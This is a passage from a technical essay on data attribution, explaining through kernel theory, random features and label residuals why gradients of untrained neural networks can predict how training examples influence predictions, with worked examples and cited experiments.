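The law of large numbers explains the kernel at the start of training, but not why training barely changes it. Each unit's gradient contains the factor $1/\sqrt m$, so training moves the unit's weights by an amount of order $1/\sqrt m$ and changes its contribution to the output by an amount of order $1/m$. The changes from all $m$ units add up, so the output can still change as much as training requires. But the kernel changes only when a unit switches between active and inactive on some input. A movement this small can switch a unit only if $w_r\cdot x$ is already within about $1/\sqrt m$ of zero, which is true for only a fraction of order $1/\sqrt m$ of the units. Making the network a hundred times wider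 reduces this fraction by a factor of ten. *Les Houches Lectures on Deep Learning at Large & Infinite Width* (2023) reach the same conclusion from a similar estimate for one hidden layer, and call the constancy of the kernel surprising.

Jacot and colleagues proved both results for fully connected networks of any depth. The limiting kernel depends only on the depth, the nonlinearity and the variance of the starting parameters. It can be built up one layer at a time:

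$$\Theta^{(\ell+1)}(x,x') = \Theta^{(\ell)}(x,x')\,\dot\Sigma^{(\ell+1)}(x,x') + \Sigma^{(\ell+1)}(x,x').$$

Here Θ is the kernel of the network up to a given layer, Σ is the average product of the units' outputs on the two inputs, and $\dot\Sigma$ is the average product of their slopes. The last term comes from training the new layer, and the product term comes from training all the layers below it. In the network above, training does not change the output layer, so only the product term remains. This term equals x·x' times the probability that a unit is active on both inputs.

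The proof by Jacot and colleagues makes the layers infinitely wide one after another. Lee and colleagues widened all the layers together and showed that, with a squared loss and a learning rate below a threshold, the output of a network of width n stays within order $1/\sqrt n$ of the linearized output throughout training. Most software puts the factor $1/\sqrt m$ into the starting weights instead of in front of the sum, and Lee and colleagues showed that the result still holds in that case if the learning rate shrinks as the width grows.

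### From the kernel to influence

Once the kernel is fixed, leave-one-out influence no longer requires retraining. Suppose that training minimizes the squared error plus a penalty for moving away from the starting parameters:

$$\tfrac12\sum_i\big(f(x_i)-y_i\big)^2 + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\,\lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert^2.$$

For simplicity, let all the starting outputs be zero. Write Φ for the matrix whose rows are the starting output gradients of the training examples, so that $K = \Phi\Phi^{\top}$. At the minimum the derivative is zero, which gives

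$$\theta-\theta_0 = \Phi^{\top}\beta, \qquad \beta = \frac{y-f}{\lambda},$$

where f is the list of final outputs on the training examples. Each example moves the parameters along its gradient by its final error divided by λ. Since the final outputs are $f = K\beta$, the second equation becomes $\lambda\beta = y - K\beta$. Solving for β and multiplying by the gradient on q yields

$$f(q) = k_q^{\top}(K+\lambda I)^{-1}y = \sum_i \alpha_i(q)\,y_i.$$

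This is kernel ridge regression, and λ is the ridge. The prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels, and the weights $\alpha_i(q)$ depend only on the kernel.

Now remove a training example p and train again. Let $f_{-p}$ be the new prediction function. If we put p back, but change its label to whatever $f_{-p}$ predicts for it, training again changes nothing, because the model already fits that label perfectly. So removing p has the same effect as changing its label from $y_p$ to $f_{-p}(p)$. Since predictions are weighted sums of the labels, the effect on q is

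$$f(q) - f_{-p}(q) = \alpha_p(q)\,\big(y_p - f_{-p}(p)\big).$$

This still contains a prediction of the retrained model, but setting q = p in the formula and rearranging removes it:

$$y_p - f_{-p}(p) = \frac{y_p - f(p)}{1-\alpha_p(p)}.$$

A single matrix inverse is therefore enough to compute how removing any training example changes the prediction for any test example. A training example has a large effect on the prediction for q if its label has a large weight in that prediction and a model trained on the other examples predicts its label badly.

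The weight $\alpha_p(q)$ also equals $\phi(q)^{\top}(\Phi^{\top}\Phi+\lambda I)^{-1}\phi(p)$, where φ denotes the starting gradients. Apart from the ridge and the random compression, this is the first part of the TRAK score. TRAK uses the ordinary residual instead of the leave-one-out error by omitting the division by $1-\alpha_p(p)$, which Park and colleagues found made little difference in practice. So if the kernel stays fixed, an untrained network gives TRAK the right weights but the wrong residuals, as an untrained logistic regression does. Park and colleagues acknowledge that TRAK works only as well as the linear approximation, though they expect it to hold for larger models too.

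### An example with two training points

Let the kernel be cos θ (π − θ)/2π and the ridge λ = 0.1. The test point q lies at 0° on a circle. Training example A lies at 30° with label +1, and example B at 120° with label −1. The angle between A and B is 90°, so their kernel value is 0 and neither affects the prediction for the other. Each has a kernel value of 0.5 with itself. The weight of each label is therefore the example's kernel value with q divided by 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6.

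| Example | Label | Kernel value with q | Weight in the prediction for q | Weight × label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (30°) | +1 | 0.361 | 0.601 | 0.601 |
| B (120°) | −1 | −0.083 | −0.139 | 0.139 |

We can calculate the influence of A and B on q without training the network. The prediction for q is 0.601 + 0.139 = 0.740. Removing A lowers it by 0.601, and removing B lowers it by 0.139. B raises the prediction despite its negative label because q lies on the opposite side of the circle from B and the kernel between them is negative. If q's correct label is +1, removing A raises the loss on q from 0.034 to 0.371, an influence of 0.337. Removing B raises it to 0.079, an influence of 0.046.

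Suppose the training set contains two copies of A. Removing one lowers the prediction by only 0.055, because A's label can still be predicted fairly well from the other. The kernel value between A and q is still 0.361, so plain gradient dot products would not reflect the difference the second copy makes.

The example also shows why trained gradients are not always better. After training, the model's output on A is 0.833, so A's residual is only 0.167. A formula that multiplies the weight by this residual predicts that removing A lowers the output by 0.100, one sixth of the true effect. Zhang and Zhang proved that influence functions have this problem in very wide networks. The error, as a share of the true influence, is at least roughly $\mu/(\mu+\lambda)$, where μ is the smallest eigenvalue of K. In this example, the bound is 0.5/0.6, or five sixths. With a weak ridge, the network fits its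 training data almost perfectly, so its residuals nearly vanish.

Before training, every output is 0, so the errors on A and B both have size 1. Multiplying these errors by the weights gives exactly the right answers, 0.601 and 0.139, but only because A and B don't help to predict each other. With two copies of A, the same calculation gives 0.328 for each copy instead of 0.055. Many examples in a real dataset have near-copies, and using the errors from before training exaggerates their influence.

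### Does the kernel predict influence in real networks?

Zhang and Zhang tested the kernel formula against actual retraining. They used 5,000 training images from two classes, either the digits 7 and 9 from MNIST or cars and planes from CIFAR-10. They predicted influence from the infinite-width kernel, which can be computed without a network, even an untrained one. Then they trained networks with one hidden layer of 10,000 to 80,000 units on the data with and without particular images, and compared the predicted and actual changes in test loss.

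| Hidden units | MNIST, Pearson | MNIST, Spearman | CIFAR-10, Pearson | CIFAR-10, Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.977 | 0.934 | 0.968 | 0.858 |
| 20,000 | 0.980 | 0.953 | 0.981 | 0.867 |
| 40,000 | 0.987 | 0.957 | 0.990 | 0.915 |
| 80,000 | 0.996 | 0.973 | 0.996 | 0.961 |

The agreement is very close and improves with width, as the theory predicts, but the conditions were favorable. The networks were trained with a squared loss and a penalty for moving the weights away from their starting values. Those starting values were very small, and the output layer was fixed. Zhang and Zhang plot the comparison for the 40 most influential training images, which are easier to rank than images with almost no influence. The networks were also very large for the task. On MNIST, 80,000 units with 784 weights each gave about 63 million weights for 5,000 images.

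Their theorem requires a much wider network. For a fixed ridge, the required width grows at least as fast as the eighth power of the number of training examples. With 5,000 examples, that factor alone is about 4 × 10²⁹ hidden units. The proof relies on this width, but the experiments show that 10,000 units can be enough for the kernel to be useful. The theorem doesn't cover the networks that people normally train, so for them the explanation depends on how much their kernels change.

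Influence can change during training even when the kernel is fixed. Zhang and Zhang used the kernel equations to follow influence over time after flipping 40% of the labels. Early on, correctly labeled images had the most influence on most test images. Mislabeled images then became dominant as the network began to fit them, and later lost some of their influence. The equations describe these changes in advance, but a score that ignores training time can match the influence at only one moment in training.

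Zhang and colleagues provide some indirect evidence from an ordinary convolutional network. They trained several substitutes for ResNet-9 and tested the substitutes' TRAK scores against retrained ResNet-9 networks. ResNet-9's own scores had an LDS of 0.324. A wider version matched this, and a version with a quarter of the parameters reached 0.284. A plain fully connected network reached only 0.052, and ResNet-18, from the same family as ResNet-9, reached 0.099. This fits the kernel explanation, since the limiting kernel depends on the architecture, not the width. However, all the substitutes were trained networks, and networks with similar architectures probably also learn similar features.

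### Why averaging over random networks helps

Zhang and colleagues got better TRAK scores when they averaged over more untrained networks. In the kernel explanation, each random network gives a noisy estimate of the same limiting kernel, and averaging reduces the noise.

In the network with one hidden layer, two inputs 30° apart both activate a given unit with probability 5/12, so the limiting kernel value is 0.361. With 100 units, the kernel value varies around 0.361 with a standard deviation of 0.043, which is enough to reorder training examples with similar influence. With 10,000 units, the standard deviation is 0.004. Averaging the kernels of 100 separate networks with 100 units each gives the same standard deviation, because both methods average over 10,000 independent random units.

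Deeper networks follow this rule closely but not exactly. Jacot and colleagues computed the kernels of ten random networks of width 500 and ten of width 10,000. The kernels of the narrower networks varied more, but the average was nearly the same at both widths. In the wide networks Lee and colleagues studied, the starting kernel differed from the infinite-width limit by more than it changed during training. The random start may therefore add more error to an attribution score than the lack of training does.

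Starting outputs also add noise, because they give the residuals random differences unrelated to the data. These differences also cancel out when averaged over many networks. The retrained networks used to test the scores vary for the same reason, even at infinite width, because the term in brackets in the formula for $f_\infty(q)$ differs from one start to the next. *Training-Free Neural Active Learning with Initialization-Robustness Guarantees* (Hemachandra, Dai and colleagues, 2023) calculates the mean and variance of a wide network's trained outputs before it is trained. The mean is $k_q^{\top}K^{-1}y$, which doesn't contain the starting outputs. The paper uses an approximation of the variance to choose which examples people should label.

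TRAK, though, averages regression weights rather than kernels. It computes the weights separately for each network, and they already contain an inverse matrix. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) calls the averaged quantities "kernel scores", which can hide the distinction. Averaging after inverting generally gives a different result from averaging before. Suppose two random networks both give A and q a kernel value of 0.36, but one gives A a value of 0.45 with itself and the other gives 0.55. With a ridge of 0.1, the weights are 0.36/0.55 = 0.655 and 0.36/0.65 = 0.554, and their average is 0.604. Averaging the kernels first gives 0.36/0.60 = 0.600.

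The gap is small here, but it can grow when there are thousands of training examples and no ridge, because small errors in a nearly singular matrix produce large errors in its inverse. Adding more networks removes the random noise from TRAK's scores but not this bias, which shrinks only as the networks get wider.

The benefit of averaging is also only weak evidence for the kernel explanation, because averaging helps whenever random networks share a signal and have independent noise, whether or not their kernels stay fixed during training.

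### Kernel scores for whole datasets and single examples

The two methods that value whole datasets or single examples before training also test the kernel explanation, using larger networks. Both build on the quantity $y^{\top}K^{-1}y$, which measures how hard it is to fit the labels $y$ with the kernel $K$. It is small when similar inputs have similar labels. For a wide network with one hidden layer, its square root limits how far the weights move during training, and the quantity also appears in a bound on the error on new data.

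Wu, Shu and Low (2022), in *DAVINZ*, score a dataset S of n examples for its usefulness on a validation set T:

$$\text{score}(S) = -c\,\sqrt{\frac{(y-f_0)^{\top}K^{-1}(y-f_0)}{n}} - d(S,T).$$

K is the empirical tangent kernel of the untrained network, $f_0$ its starting outputs, d a measure of how much the inputs in the two datasets differ, and c a constant that balances the two terms. On 200 random MNIST datasets, the score correlated at 0.954 with the validation accuracy of trained networks. The datasets varied in size, up to 10,000 images, so much of this correlation may arise because larger datasets are better.

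A harder test used ten datasets, each with images of only one class, and measured the effect of leaving out each dataset in turn. With ResNet-18, DAVINZ's scores had a correlation of 0.85 with the true effects on MNIST and 0.55 on CIFAR-10. Influence functions reached correlations of 0.42 and 0.08. Training a network for 300 epochs on each combination of datasets reached 0.99 and 0.63, but took about three hours per dataset collection, while DAVINZ took about three minutes.

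*Data Valuation Without Training of a Model* defines the complexity gap, a score for single examples. It is the amount by which $y^{\top}K^{-1}y$ falls when p leaves the training set, where K is the one-hidden-layer kernel from the example above. With the leave-one-out formula and no ridge, the score simplifies to

$$\text{CG}(p) = (K^{-1})_{pp}\,\big(y_p - f_{-p}(p)\big)^2.$$

An example scores high if the other examples predict its label badly. The complexity gap doesn't depend on a test point, so A and B both score 2 × 1² = 2, even though A matters far more to q. The score also can't distinguish helpful examples from harmful ones. When Zhang and Zhang sorted training images into ten groups by influence and computed a similar measure for each group, the most helpful and most harmful groups had the highest values.

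The complexity gap still works well for choosing training data. Removing the 40% of CIFAR-10 images with the lowest scores reduced ResNet-18's test accuracy by less than one percentage point. The GraNd score, which is the gradient length at random starting values, failed at the same kind of task. When 20% of the labels in FashionMNIST were wrong, checking images in order of their complexity gap found the errors almost as quickly as possible. On CIFAR-100, which has photographs like CIFAR-10's but 100 classes, the scores separated correct and incorrect labels less clearly.

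On CIFAR-100, the complexity gap correlated better with scores that require training when it used the inverse of K rather than K itself. Its rank correlations with three such scores were between 0.29 and 0.53. The version with K, which depends only on the network's output after one training step, had correlations between 0.09 and 0.24. The inverse accounts for the whole of training under a fixed kernel, so this result favors the kernel explanation over the idea that the first step alone contains the useful information.

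But the complexity gap uses the kernel of a network with one hidden layer, applied directly to pixels, while the pruning tests used deep residual networks, whose kernels are quite different. Its success therefore doesn't show that those networks kept their initial kernels. A rough measure of image similarity, combined with the labels, was enough to find the examples that mattered.

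## Second explanation: random features compare inputs and residuals compare labels

If rough image similarity, combined with the labels, is enough to find important examples, then an untrained network's gradients may work because they reflect only which inputs look alike and which examples share a label. This explanation doesn't require the kernel to stay fixed. Even if training changes the network's features a great deal, a photograph of a tabby may still affect predictions on other tabbies more than predictions on trucks.

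### What a single layer's gradient contains

A layer receives a list of numbers a, called activations, from the layer below. In the first layer, the activations are the pixels. The layer multiplies them by a matrix of weights W to get z = Wa. Backpropagation, the standard procedure for computing gradients, finds the derivative of the loss with respect to each entry of z. Write δ for the list of these derivatives, the layer's error. The weight in row i and column j multiplies $a_j$ and adds the result to $z_i$, so the derivative of the loss with respect to that weight is $\delta_i a_j$. The layer's gradient is therefore the outer product $\delta a^{\top}$, a table of every error times every activation. For two examples p and q, the dot product of the gradients splits into two factors:

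$$\sum_{i,j}\delta_{p,i}\,a_{p,j}\,\delta_{q,i}\,a_{q,j} = (\delta_p\cdot\delta_q)\,(a_p\cdot a_q).$$

Suppose p has activations (2, 1), q has activations (1, 1), and both have the error (0.5, −0.5). The activations have dot product 3 and the errors have dot product 0.5, so the gradients have dot product 1.5. If q's error were (−0.5, 0.5) instead, the gradients would have dot product −1.5, even though neither input changed.

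The identity is exact and holds for random weights as well as trained ones. In *The Geometry of Updates*, Sweeney (2026) uses it to prove that two tasks can have identical activations but perpendicular last-layer gradients, for instance when they share no labels. Sweeney also tested this on language models, choosing which source task to train on for a given target task. Sweeney set up the prompts so that the activations were identical and only the label word differed. A method that compared activations alone picked the best source 20% of the time, which is chance, while one that also used the errors did so 67% of the time. When the data varied more naturally, activations alone could do about as well.

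For a whole network, the dot product is the sum of these products over the layers. Each layer's error is the residual passed down through the layers above. At every step, backpropagation multiplies the error by the transposed weights and sets it to zero for inactive units. In a wide network with random weights, the multiplication approximately preserves dot products up to a constant, and only units active on both inputs contribute. The errors of p and q in layer ℓ therefore have a dot product close to $c_\ell\,(r_p\cdot r_q)$, where r is the residual and $c_\ell$ is a positive number that is larger when the two inputs activate the same units. This gives

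$$\nabla L(p)\cdot\nabla L(q) \approx (r_p\cdot r_q)\,\sum_\ell c_\ell\,(a_p^{\ell}\cdot a_q^{\ell}).$$

The first factor compares labels, and the sum compares inputs. *Input Similarity from the Neural Network Perspective* (2021) defines the similarity of two inputs in nearly the same way, by how much a training step on one changes the network's output on the other.

The approximation is rougher in a narrow network. *Layer-Aware Influence for Online Data Valuation Estimation* (2025) describes how units that are active for only some inputs add noise to the error as it passes down, so the lower layers of a deep network compare labels less reliably. The lower layers still contribute to the comparison, because in a wide untrained network the length of each layer's gradient depends only on the input and the output, according to *The Benefits of Over-parameterization at Initialization in Deep ReLU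 Networks* (2019).

A bias, the constant that a layer adds to an output, acts like a weight on an activation that always equals 1, so its gradient is just the error and doesn't compare inputs. Yeh, Taly and colleagues, in *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence*, found that biases can make attribution scores less accurate. They trained a small convolutional network to classify news articles and scored the training examples with TracIn. Removing the top-scored examples and retraining lowered the predicted value for the correct class by 0.036 on average. When they left the 102 biases out of the scores, it fell by 0.065.

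### How residuals compare labels

In an untrained classifier with ten classes, the residual is about −0.9 for the correct class and 0.1 for each of the others. If two examples have the same label, their residuals are equal, so the dot product of the residuals is the squared length calculated earlier, 0.9. If the labels differ, the two large entries are in different positions, and the dot product is 2 × (−0.9 × 0.1) + 8 × 0.1² = −0.1. With C classes, the values are 1 − 1/C for matching labels and −1/C for different labels.

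A ReLU, the common nonlinearity that replaces negative values with zero, leaves no negative activations, so the activation products aren't negative either. With these uniform predictions, plain gradient dot products rank every training example with q's label above every example with a different label. Greater similarity to q raises the score of examples that share its label and lowers the score of the others. In a set of cat and dog photographs, the lowest-scoring example for a photograph labeled "cat" is therefore the dog that looks most like it. This ranking is a reasonable guess about influence in a trained network too.

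Training makes residuals smaller but may not change this pattern much. *Class based Influence Functions for Error Detection* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2023) gives formulas for the dot products of two examples that a network predicts with equal confidence, with the remaining probability spread evenly over the wrong classes. The loss-gradient columns below follow from those formulas.

| Probability of the correct label | Loss gradients, same label | Loss gradients, different labels | TRAK, same label | TRAK, different labels |
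|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (untrained) | 0.9 | −0.1 | 1.11 | −0.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.278 | −0.031 | 1.11 | −0.12 |
| 0.99 | 0.00011 | −0.000012 | 1.11 | −0.12 |

The ratio between the two loss-gradient columns is always −9. The values for TRAK don't change at all. TRAK uses the gradient of the output f = log(π/(1 − π)), where π is the probability of the correct label, and the loss is log(1 + e^(−f)). By the chain rule,

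$$\nabla L = -(1-\pi)\,\nabla f, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \nabla f = -\frac{\nabla L}{1-\pi}.$$

The output gradient thus contains the same residual as the loss gradient, but with the opposite sign and divided by 1 − π. The division cancels the residual's shrinkage as the network becomes more confident. TRAK's features therefore also contain the label, as Park and colleagues note for the version with many classes, in addition to the separate residual factor in its formula. An untrained network gets the separate factor wrong, but its features represent the label nearly correctly.

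In practice, trained networks spread probability unevenly over the wrong classes. When a network classifies a cat with low confidence, it probably gives "dog" more probability than "airplane". An untrained network has no information about which classes are easy to confuse, and averaging over many random networks reduces the noise in the residuals but doesn't add that information.

### Finding mislabeled examples without training

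A mislabeled image combines the activations of one class with the residual of another. Suppose two images of the same digit have an activation similarity of 0.8, two images of different digits have a similarity of 0.5, and all ten digits are equally common. The table compares two images of a 3 with a correctly labeled reference set.

| Reference images | Share of the set | Dot product with a 3 labeled "3" | Dot product with a 3 labeled "7" |
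|---|---|---|---|
| 3s | 10% | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 | −0.1 × 0.8 = −0.08 |
| 7s | 10% | −0.1 × 0.5 = −0.05 | 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 |
| Other digits | 80% | −0.1 × 0.5 = −0.05 | −0.1 × 0.5 = −0.05 |
| Average | | 0.027 | −0.003 |

Only the correctly labeled image agrees with the reference set on average. If all pairs of images had similarity 0.5, the average agreement would be zero for both. The method therefore needs random activations that are at least slightly more similar within a class than between classes, but it doesn't need a trained network.

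Nguyen and colleagues found this pattern in trained language models. On film reviews, gradients of correctly labeled examples from the same class almost always had a positive dot product. For examples from different classes, the dot products clustered around zero and could have either sign. Nguyen and colleagues therefore averaged the dot products separately for each class in the reference set and used the lowest average to detect errors. This found more wrong labels than averaging over the whole set. In the table, the lowest value is −0.08 for the mislabeled image and −0.05 for the correctly labeled one.

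Zhang and colleagues instead used self-influence in their test on untrained networks. TracIn's self-influence depends only on gradient length and can't reveal a wrong label, but TRAK's also depends on the other examples. Imagine 100 images of a 3 with identical activations, of which 99 have the label "3" and one has the label "7". The 99 correctly labeled images share one gradient direction, and the quantity $\phi(p)^{\top}(\Phi^{\top}\Phi)^{-1}\phi(p)$ is 1/99 for each of them. No other image shares the mislabeled image's gradient direction, and its value is 1.

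This no longer works with two classes. A flipped label only reverses the sign of the output gradient, and the sign cancels because the gradient appears twice in the formula, so all 100 images would get 1/100. Zhang and colleagues report AUCs above 0.5 for TRAK on untrained networks. That makes sense for the ten digits, but an AUC clearly above 0.5 on cats and dogs would need another explanation. With two classes, comparing each image with a clean reference set would be a better test, since reversing the sign also reverses the average agreement.

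### Why random layers preserve similarity

Residuals provide the label information, while the comparison of inputs depends on the activations, which in an untrained network are random functions of the input. Researchers call these functions random features when they keep them fixed and fit only a linear layer on top. The idea goes back to the random connections in Rosenblatt's perceptron, a learning machine of the 1950s. Rahimi and Recht, in *Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines* (2007), turned it into a method with guarantees. They computed a list of random features for each input, chosen so that dot products between the lists approximate a kernel, a function that measures the similarity of two inputs. This avoids computing the kernel for every pair of training examples.

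One such feature is $\sqrt2\cos(w\cdot x+b)$, where w comes from a bell curve and b is a random angle. The product of this feature for two inputs is

$$2\cos(w\cdot x+b)\cos(w\cdot x'+b) = \cos\big(w\cdot(x-x')\big)+\cos\big(w\cdot(x+x')+2b\big).$$

The last term averages to zero over the random angle. The other term averages to $e^{-\lVert x-x'\rVert^2/2}$, which is 1 for identical inputs and falls toward zero as they move apart. A single random feature estimates this similarity poorly, but the average over $D$ features has an error of order $1/\sqrt D$.

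A ReLU layer works in a similar way. With random weights from a bell curve and two inputs at an angle θ, the cosine similarity of the layer's outputs approaches

$$\frac{\sin\theta+(\pi-\theta)\cos\theta}{\pi}$$

as the layer gets wider. The table shows this similarity after one and two random layers. The last column gives the similarity of gradients for the hidden weights in a network with one hidden layer. All the values are relative to identical inputs.

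| Angle between inputs | Inputs | After one random layer | After two random layers | Gradients of hidden weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 30° | 0.866 | 0.881 | 0.893 | 0.722 |
| 60° | 0.5 | 0.609 | 0.684 | 0.333 |
| 90° | 0 | 0.318 | 0.494 | 0 |

Random layers preserve the order of the similarities between inputs, but every layer makes all the inputs look more alike. The layers don't sort images into classes. *Deep Neural Networks with Random Gaussian Weights* (2015) asserted that random layers shrink distances most between inputs at small angles, which would pull members of the same class together. *Comments on "Deep Neural Networks with Random Gaussian Weights"* (2019) quotes later papers that repeated this. But for inputs of equal length, the formula gives more shrinkage at larger angles, with one layer reducing the squared distance by 11% at 30° and by 32% at 90°.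 In both the formula and the 2015 paper, a random network doesn't depend on the labels, so all the information about labels must come from the residuals.

### The last layer and all the others

The last layer's gradient compares inputs only through the activations that enter that layer, so using this gradient alone amounts to fitting a linear layer on random features. The full gradient adds a comparison for each layer below. In the table, the gradients of the hidden weights distinguish inputs more sharply than the activations do. For inputs 60° apart, the similarity is 0.333 for these gradients and 0.609 for the activations, because the grad

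ients compare the original inputs and count only units active on both.

Yeh and colleagues found a similar difference in their trained news classifier. The average cosine similarity between gradients of two test examples was 0.035 in the first layer, which stores a list of numbers for each word, and 0.23 in the last. Removing the training examples that scored highest in the first layer lowered the correct class's predicted value by 0.077, while removing those that scored highest in the last layer lowered it by 0.016. They attribute this to "shared logic", meaning the last layer responds to many different examples in the same way. Random layers also make inputs look more alike, so an untrained network's lower layers probably contribute much of its useful signal.

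The last layer is still useful in pretrained language models, whose activations are already heavily trained. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) estimates how training on one token (a word or part of a word) affects another using only this layer's residuals and activations. In the experiments with instruction data, Zhang, Wong and colleagues compared last-layer gradients with RDS+, a selection method that uses activations but not residuals. They measured how well the average gradient of each method's selected examples matched that of LESS, the method with a warm-up. After subtracting the mean gradient, the cosine similarity was 0.29 for last-layer gradients and 0.03 for RDS+. Using activations alone lost most of the similarity, although the two methods also differ in how they combine activations within a text.

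Representer point selection is hard to reconcile with this explanation. It multiplies activation similarity in the last layer by a derivative of the loss, so it seems to have what the explanation requires, but its LDS in an untrained network was close to zero. Weak random features can't be the whole reason, because in a logistic regression, where the last layer is the only layer, representer points compare exactly the same inputs as TracIn, which did better than chance. The labels may explain the difference. Representer point selection takes the derivative for one chosen class, and if that is the class the network predicts, the choice is more or less random in an untrained network.

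### Building small datasets with random networks

Dataset distillation provides more evidence that random features can show what a network will learn from. It replaces a large training set with a few artificial examples, so that a network trained on them performs nearly as well as one trained on all the data. Zhao and Bilen (2021), in *Dataset Condensation with Distribution Matching*, did this without training the networks that guide the process. They drew a random network, computed the average activations of the real images in each class, and adjusted the artificial images of that class to bring their average activations closer to the real ones. They then repeated these steps with a new random network.

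*Efficient Dataset Distillation using Random Feature Approximation* (Loo, Hasani and colleagues, 2022) used random networks to approximate an infinite-width kernel. The method adjusted a set of artificial images until a kernel regression fitted to them predicted the labels of real images. It was at least 100 times faster than an earlier method that computed its kernel exactly, and ordinary networks could learn from the resulting images.

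Both methods combine random activations with labels, as the gradient of an untrained network does. But they optimize a set of images over many steps and many random networks, which is easier than estimating how one image affects another. A set can match the averages of its class even if the similarities between individual images are unreliable.

### What random features cannot learn

A fixed measure of similarity can't adapt to the task. In *On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks*, Yehudai and Shamir (2019) proved that this can severely limit how well random features approximate a single ReLU unit, $\max(0, w\cdot x+b)$, when the d inputs come from a bell curve. For some choice of w and b, either the number of features or the size of their weights must grow exponentially with d to reach a mean squared error of 1/50. This holds even if the features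 are deep networks, as long as their parameters stay random. Gradient descent learns such a unit easily because it can turn a unit's weights toward the right direction.

The same paper also proves that networks near their random starting values can learn polynomials of low degree, though the width required grows exponentially with the degree. *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension* (Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues, 2019) compares random features, which use only the last layer, with the gradients of the hidden weights in the layer below. With unlimited data and between d and d² hidden units, random features can fit only the linear part of a function, while the hidden-weight gradients can also fit the quadratic part. Multiplying the width by d adds one degree to both. In simulations, random features predicted a simple sum and difference of squares no better than a constant would.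 The hidden-weight gradients learned that function but failed on a cubic one. The comparison is at equal width, so the hidden-weight model has d times as many adjustable weights.

The amount of data also limits what a kernel can learn, even at infinite width. If inputs with d values each are spread evenly over a sphere, kernels of fully connected networks can learn only a linear function from fewer than about d² training examples. The cat and dog images have 3,072 values each, so d² is about 9.4 million, while the LDS tests used 5,000 images. Photographs are far from evenly spread, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly, but it shows how little can be learned from a general measure of similarity when inputs have many dimensions.

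If each input is a list of 100 values, each +1 or −1, and the label is the product of the first two, a network that has learned this rule uses only those two values. They should therefore largely determine which training examples affect a given prediction. A random network compares inputs on all 100 values. The 98 irrelevant values shift the average agreement between two inputs by about 0.1 in either direction, while the two relevant ones can shift it by at most 0.02, so untrained gradients would do badly on this task. If the second explanation is correct, scores from untrained networks should fall furthest behind those from trained networks on tasks like this, where the useful features are hard to see in the raw input.

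### Similarity depends on the architecture

Random features aren't all alike, because the architecture determines what they compare. A fully connected network compares the pixel in one position with the pixel in the same position. If someone scrambled the pixels of every image in the same way, the similarities in a wide random network would stay the same. A convolutional layer applies the same small set of weights at every position, so its gradient is a sum of outer products, one for each position:

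$$\nabla_W L(p)\cdot\nabla_W L(q) = \sum_{s,t}(\delta_p^{s}\cdot\delta_q^{t})\,(a_p^{s}\cdot a_q^{t}).$$

Here s runs over the positions in p, and t over the positions in q. The layer compares every patch of one image with every patch of the other and weights each comparison by how well the errors at those positions agree. Two photographs of a cat can therefore count as similar even if the cat's ear is in a different place in each.

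Zhang and colleagues' full results with substitutes for ResNet-9 suggest that this matters. Each LDS in the table compares a trained substitute's TRAK scores with the outputs of retrained ResNet-9 networks.

| Network that provided the scores | Parameters relative to ResNet-9 | LDS |
|---|---|---|
| Wider ResNet-9 | 1.57 | 0.324 |
| ResNet-9 itself | 1 | 0.324 |
| Narrower ResNet-9 | 0.25 | 0.284 |
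| Deeper ResNet-9 | 2.28 | 0.277 |
| TinyResNet, with one stage fewer | 0.015 | 0.212 |
| Plain convolutional network | 0.055 | 0.137 |
| ResNet-18 | 2.31 | 0.099 |
| Logistic regression | 0.0013 | 0.054 |
| Multilayer perceptron (fully connected) | 0.041 | 0.052 |

TinyResNet has less than half as many parameters as the multilayer perceptron, but its LDS is four times as high. Training the substitutes to match ResNet-9's outputs made little difference. The perceptron's score rose only to 0.066, and the plain convolutional network's fell to 0.118. So a network can produce outputs similar to ResNet-9's without having similar gradients.

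This evidence is indirect, since all the substitutes were trained and their scores may reflect what they learned. The perceptron was also very narrow, since its parameter count allows at most 64 units in the first hidden layer. If comparing patches were enough, ResNet-18 should have done much better, because it has convolutions and shortcuts like the deeper ResNet-9 and slightly more parameters. Its LDS is about a third of ResNet-9's. Running all nine networks at random starting values would show whether the ranking depends on training.

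### Baselines that need no network

The logistic regression in the table is close to a baseline without a network, because its features are the pixels. Its score of 0.054 is roughly what TRAK's formula can achieve with pixels and labels. If an untrained ResNet-9 had an LDS near 0.05, the network would be adding almost nothing. A clearly higher LDS would mean that its architecture gives a better basis for comparing images than raw pixels do. Zhang and colleagues set aside simple measures such as word overlap and nearest neighbors because these describe the data and not a particular model's behavior. If the second explanation is correct, the same objection applies to much of what an untrained gradient measures.

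Several other baselines would narrow down the source of the signal:

| Baseline | What it would test |
|---|---|
| The label factor alone, 1 − 1/C for a match and −1/C otherwise | Whether the scores need the inputs at all |
| Pixel similarity times the label factor | Whether the scores need a network |
| Patch similarity times the label factor | Whether comparing patches accounts for the advantage of convolutional networks |
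| Activation similarity in the same random network, without labels | How much the residuals add |
| Gradients of the same random network on images with scrambled pixels | Whether the scores depend on the layout of the image |

Even the label factor alone might give an LDS above zero. The number of cats in a random half of 5,000 cat and dog images varies with a standard deviation of about 18. A network trained on more cats probably assigns slightly higher probability to "cat", and a score that only counts matching labels would predict this.

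Like the patch baseline, *Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (2025) compares local patches, tracing generated images to training images without access to the generator or its gradients. A baseline for text would also have to match the format of the answers, because *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (2026) found that format governs gradient similarity in language models. If an untrained network beat the patch and label baselines on the same retrained models, that would be evidence that similarity alone doesn't explain its success.

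## Third explanation: the first gradient step points toward the task

If each input has 100 values and its label is the product of the first two, a random network still compares inputs on all 100. But every loss gradient also depends on a label, and the labels carry information about which values matter. Averaging the gradients over many examples tends to cancel the parts unrelated to the labels, and what remains can point toward the features the task depends on. Theorists have proved this for simple, randomly initialized networks. If training mostly continues in the direction of its first step, the initial gradients could predict influence in the trained network even though training changes its features.

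### One neuron's first step

Suppose that each input x is a list of d independent values from a standard bell curve, and that its label depends on only one direction β, a vector of length 1:

$$y = g(\beta\cdot x).$$

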